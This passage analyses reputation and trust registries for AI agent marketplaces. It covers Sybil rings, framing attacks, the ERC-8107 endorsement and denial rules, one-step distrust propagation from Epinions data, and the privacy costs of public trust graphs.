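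Lowering ring members' scores or excluding them steers others away from these agents because of their membership, even though they may be competent. Exclusion also encourages whitewashing, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes as abandoning an identity with a bad record and starting again with a new one. Exclusion does more harm to a wrongly accused agent, which loses a record of real work, than to X's owner, who can replace a manufactured reputation for little more than the fees.

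A marketplace can also show clients the suspicious links and let them decide, or it can limit what any poorly connected group gains, without accusing anyone. Nasrulin and colleagues assume that other participants cannot tell fake identities from honest ones, so their method does not depend on identifying the fakes. The payment limit of Zhang and colleagues doesn't either. Such limits avoid false accusations, but honest agents with few connections still get less business.

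### Framing a competitor

If a marketplace penalises agents for receiving suspicious endorsements, owners can harm competitors by sending them such endorsements. Suppose X's owner funds twenty wallets from one account and uses each to rate A 100, for about five cents in fees on Base. Under ERC-8004, A can reply to these ratings but cannot refuse them, so it loses standing if the marketplace penalises agents that have many ratings from linked wallets.

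Such an attack might need few identities under MolTrust's cluster rule, which has an overlap threshold of 0.8. A has two endorsers, S and C. If eight fake identities joined the registry and endorsed both A and a throwaway agent, those two agents would share eight of their ten endorsers, just enough to link them and trigger the penalty.

If the marketplace ignores the suspicious ratings instead, A's score stays where it was before the attack. The marketplace does not need to know whether A's owner or a competitor paid for the ratings, because neither gains anything. But this deters owners only weakly, because one who buys fake praise risks only the price and may keep trying until some of it escapes detection.

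A marketplace that wants to deter fraud can penalise agents for the endorsements they give rather than those they receive, because anyone can endorse agent A, but nobody can make A endorse another agent without stealing its key. AgentValve applies this principle by reducing the influence of the agents that led a payer to a cheat. Evidence that A's owner paid for the fake ratings would also justify a penalty.

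Ignoring suspicious ratings is safe only if a competitor cannot make honest ratings look suspicious. Grouping reviewers by first funder, as Xiong and colleagues did, does not prevent this. A client that has only made x402 payments has paid no fees, so it may never have received any of the blockchain's own currency. In a hypothetical attack, a competitor could become that client's first funder by sending its wallet a tiny amount, and fund some fake reviewers from the same account. The client would then be grouped with the fakes, and A would lose the client's later ratings.

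### Why distrust does not pass along paths

A registry can also record one agent's distrust of another as a negative edge. Suppose trust counts as +1 and distrust as −1, and a program multiplies the values along each path. If S distrusts B and B distrusts C, the product is +1, so S should trust C. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) points out that this assumes "the enemy of your enemy is your friend". But S might consider B a poor judge, and B might think the same of C. S would then have even more reason to distrust C.

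Multiplication also gives absurd results in cycles. If A trusts B, B trusts C and C distrusts A, the product is −1, which means A distrusts itself.

Guha and colleagues therefore tested a rule under which trust can travel many steps but distrust only one. Let $T$ and $D$ be the matrices of direct trust and distrust, and let $Q$ be the matrix that spreads trust by one step. After $k$ steps, the result is

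$$P^{(k)}=Q^k(T-D).$$

Distrust is applied only at the end, so S considers whom its trusted agents distrust but ignores the opinions of agents it distrusts. In the alternative, propagated distrust, $Q$ contains negative values, which are multiplied at every step.

The data came from Epinions, a review site that paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews. The site added distrust statements about six months after its launch, partly because reviewers tried to exploit the payments. The network had 131,829 users and 841,372 statements, 85% of which expressed trust. The researchers hid one statement at a time and predicted it from the rest. The table gives the error rates for two ways of combining the steps, tested on 996 statements, half expressing trust and half distrust.

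| Treatment of distrust | Result after 20 steps only | Sum of all steps, with later ones discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| One step | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| Propagated | 18.0% | 16.2% |

One-step distrust had the lowest error of all 81 combinations tested, but in the right-hand column it did worse than ignoring distrust. The test measured how well each method predicted users' own statements, not whether the distrusted users deserved their reputation. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues wrote in *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* that it had proved hard to model distrust in a way that was both logically consistent and psychologically plausible.

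Negative edges also make slander possible. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) simulated an attacker slandering a target, and the attack was much more effective when the attacker used extra accounts. Increasing the number of pre-trusted users reduced the damage. The one-step rule offers similar protection, because an accusation counts only as much as the observer trusts the accuser. Before C's mistake, S has no trust in X, Y or Z, so their accusations cannot harm A. Afterwards, they hold 44% of all trust under EigenTrust and could use it to denounce their competitors.

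### ERC-8107: endorsements, withdrawals and denials

*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposed a registry that lets agents record both endorsements and refusals. It is meant for joint actions in which an organiser has to decide which agents to admit. Agents appear under names from the Ethereum Name Service, such as alice.eth, and whoever controls a name signs its endorsements.

The text that Ethereum publishes defines four trust levels:

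| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The registry has no endorsement on record |
| None | The endorser has withdrawn its endorsement |
| Marginal | The endorser considers the agent generally trustworthy |
| Full | The endorser relies on the agent's judgment as on its own |

An endorsement can apply everywhere or only within a scope, such as commerce or gaming, and it can have an expiry date.

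The organiser names a gatekeeper and sets the conditions for entry. Someone then finds a path from the gatekeeper to the applicant outside the blockchain, because a search on it would be expensive, and submits the path for checking. The registry accepts it if:

- it starts at the gatekeeper, ends at the applicant and visits no agent twice;
- it has no more than the permitted number of endorsements, which is five by default;
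- every endorsement reaches the minimum level, by default Marginal, and has not expired;
- it passes through a required anchor, if the organiser has named any;
- no denial blocks it.

An anchor is an established agent, such as an auditor, that must appear somewhere on the path between the gatekeeper and the applicant. ERC-8107 needs only one good path and does not combine endorsements from different paths, whereas GnuPG, a common version of PGP, by default accepts a key with three marginally trusted signatures.

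A denial is separate from the trust level. If S withdraws its endorsement of B, B can still enter through A, which also endorses it, but if S denies B, every path from S that includes B fails, whoever else endorses B. An earlier draft used withdrawal for both purposes, so a gatekeeper could not stop endorsing an agent without also excluding it. Now an operator approved by the name's controller may withdraw endorsements, but only the controller can set or lift a denial.

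Denials by anyone other than the gatekeeper have little effect. If A denies X, the path S → A → C → X remains valid, because A's denial blocks only a direct step from A to X. If it blocked longer paths too, any agent on a path could veto agents further along it. The rule also limits slander, since a ring's denials do not affect the decisions of a gatekeeper outside it.

One mistaken endorsement can still admit an unlimited number of fakes. Suppose S is the gatekeeper and all the endorsements in the example are Marginal. C's mistaken endorsement admits X, which is three steps from S. X can then endorse any number of new identities at four steps, and each of those can admit more at five. The registry returns the same answer for all of them as it does for A.

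This happens because ERC-8107 uses one level for two different claims. OpenPGP, the standard behind PGP, separates whether a key is valid from how reliably its owner judges other keys. In ERC-8107, C may only want to recommend X's work, but the same endorsement also lets X vouch for others.

A limit of two steps would admit A, B and C but not X. It would fail if A had made the mistake, and it would exclude honest agents that are three steps away. Anchors would not help, because X has a valid path through each of A, B and C. If A were the only anchor, the registry would admit X and reject A, since an anchor counts only in the middle of a path.

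S can repair most of the damage by denying X, which also blocks every identity whose only path runs through X. But a denial applies to a name, so if X's owner has another name with its own path from S, the same wallet can enter under that name. A name also keeps its trust when its owner changes, so someone who buys C's name could use C's standing to endorse more fakes. For high-stakes uses, Ethereum's text recommends that endorsements expire after at most 90 days.

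### The case for recording only endorsements

A registry could avoid many of these problems by recording no negative statements. Nobody could slander A, and no program would have to interpret a chain of distrust. Agents would also have less reason to fear retaliation for an honest complaint. Where new identities are easy to create, a bad record mostly hurts agents that keep their names, because a cheat can register again under a new one.

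The main disadvantage is that a client cannot distinguish a known cheat from a newcomer. If X takes S's money and delivers nothing, S can stop endorsing X but cannot warn B. The Epinions results suggest that even a few statements of distrust can help. A reasonable compromise is for each client to accept warnings only from agents it already trusts, and to let each warning count for one step. B would then benefit from S's experience if it trusted S, and complaints from unknown wallets would have no effect.

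### Adaptation, newcomers and privacy

Rings will change their behaviour once detection leads to penalties. They can spread their endorsements thinly, hide them among links to popular agents, or earn a good reputation and then exploit it. Honest groups have no reason to hide, so the detector keeps flagging them. If the detector in the opening example caught 45% of ring members instead of 90%, it would still falsely flag 495 honest agents, and only 8% of its flags would be correct.

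Keeping the detection rules secret may slow this adaptation, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* assumes that an adversary knows the rules. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest agent to contest a flag.

Any defence puts some of the burden on newcomers. Where identities are easy to create, people distrust new ones and make them "pay their dues", which the same paper calls an inherent social cost. Xiong and colleagues recommend making feedback more expensive as its influence grows, for example by requiring a stake or giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more. This would also give a small client less influence than a well-funded ring.

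Small communities have a similar problem. If ten translators of a rare language are the only competent judges of each other's work, ignoring their mutual endorsements makes them all look like newcomers. A marketplace should then let them supply outside evidence, such as a small paid trial.

A public graph also exposes honest agents' business relationships. Endorsements may reveal a company's suppliers and customers, and funding records can link wallets that their owner had legitimate reasons to keep separate. OpenPGP users decide privately how far to trust each key owner's judgment, but ERC-8107 makes trust levels and denials public, and a denial can carry a reason such as "misbehaviour". A gatekeeper that checks applicants with its own software could keep its denials private, but a program on the blockchain can enforce only what the public record contains.

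### A score, the graph or both

A score suits a program that has to choose among hundreds of agents for a one-cent request, and it reveals less about who deals with whom. But a score can hide a serious problem. In the MolTrust example, a ring member outscored an honest specialist despite the penalty.

A client with access to the full graph can choose its own seeds and its own response to a suspected ring. But few clients can make sense of thousands of edges without software, and those that see a dense cluster may assume fraud too quickly. Access also helps a ring find out which links expose it.

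A score with a short explanation would serve most clients better than either alone. For X, the explanation could show that two of the three endorsements come from identities with the same funder as X, and that the third comes from C, which A and B both endorse. It could also give the score with and without the two suspicious endorsements. A client with $5 at stake might rely on the lower score, while one with $5,000 at stake could ask C what job its endorsement was based on.
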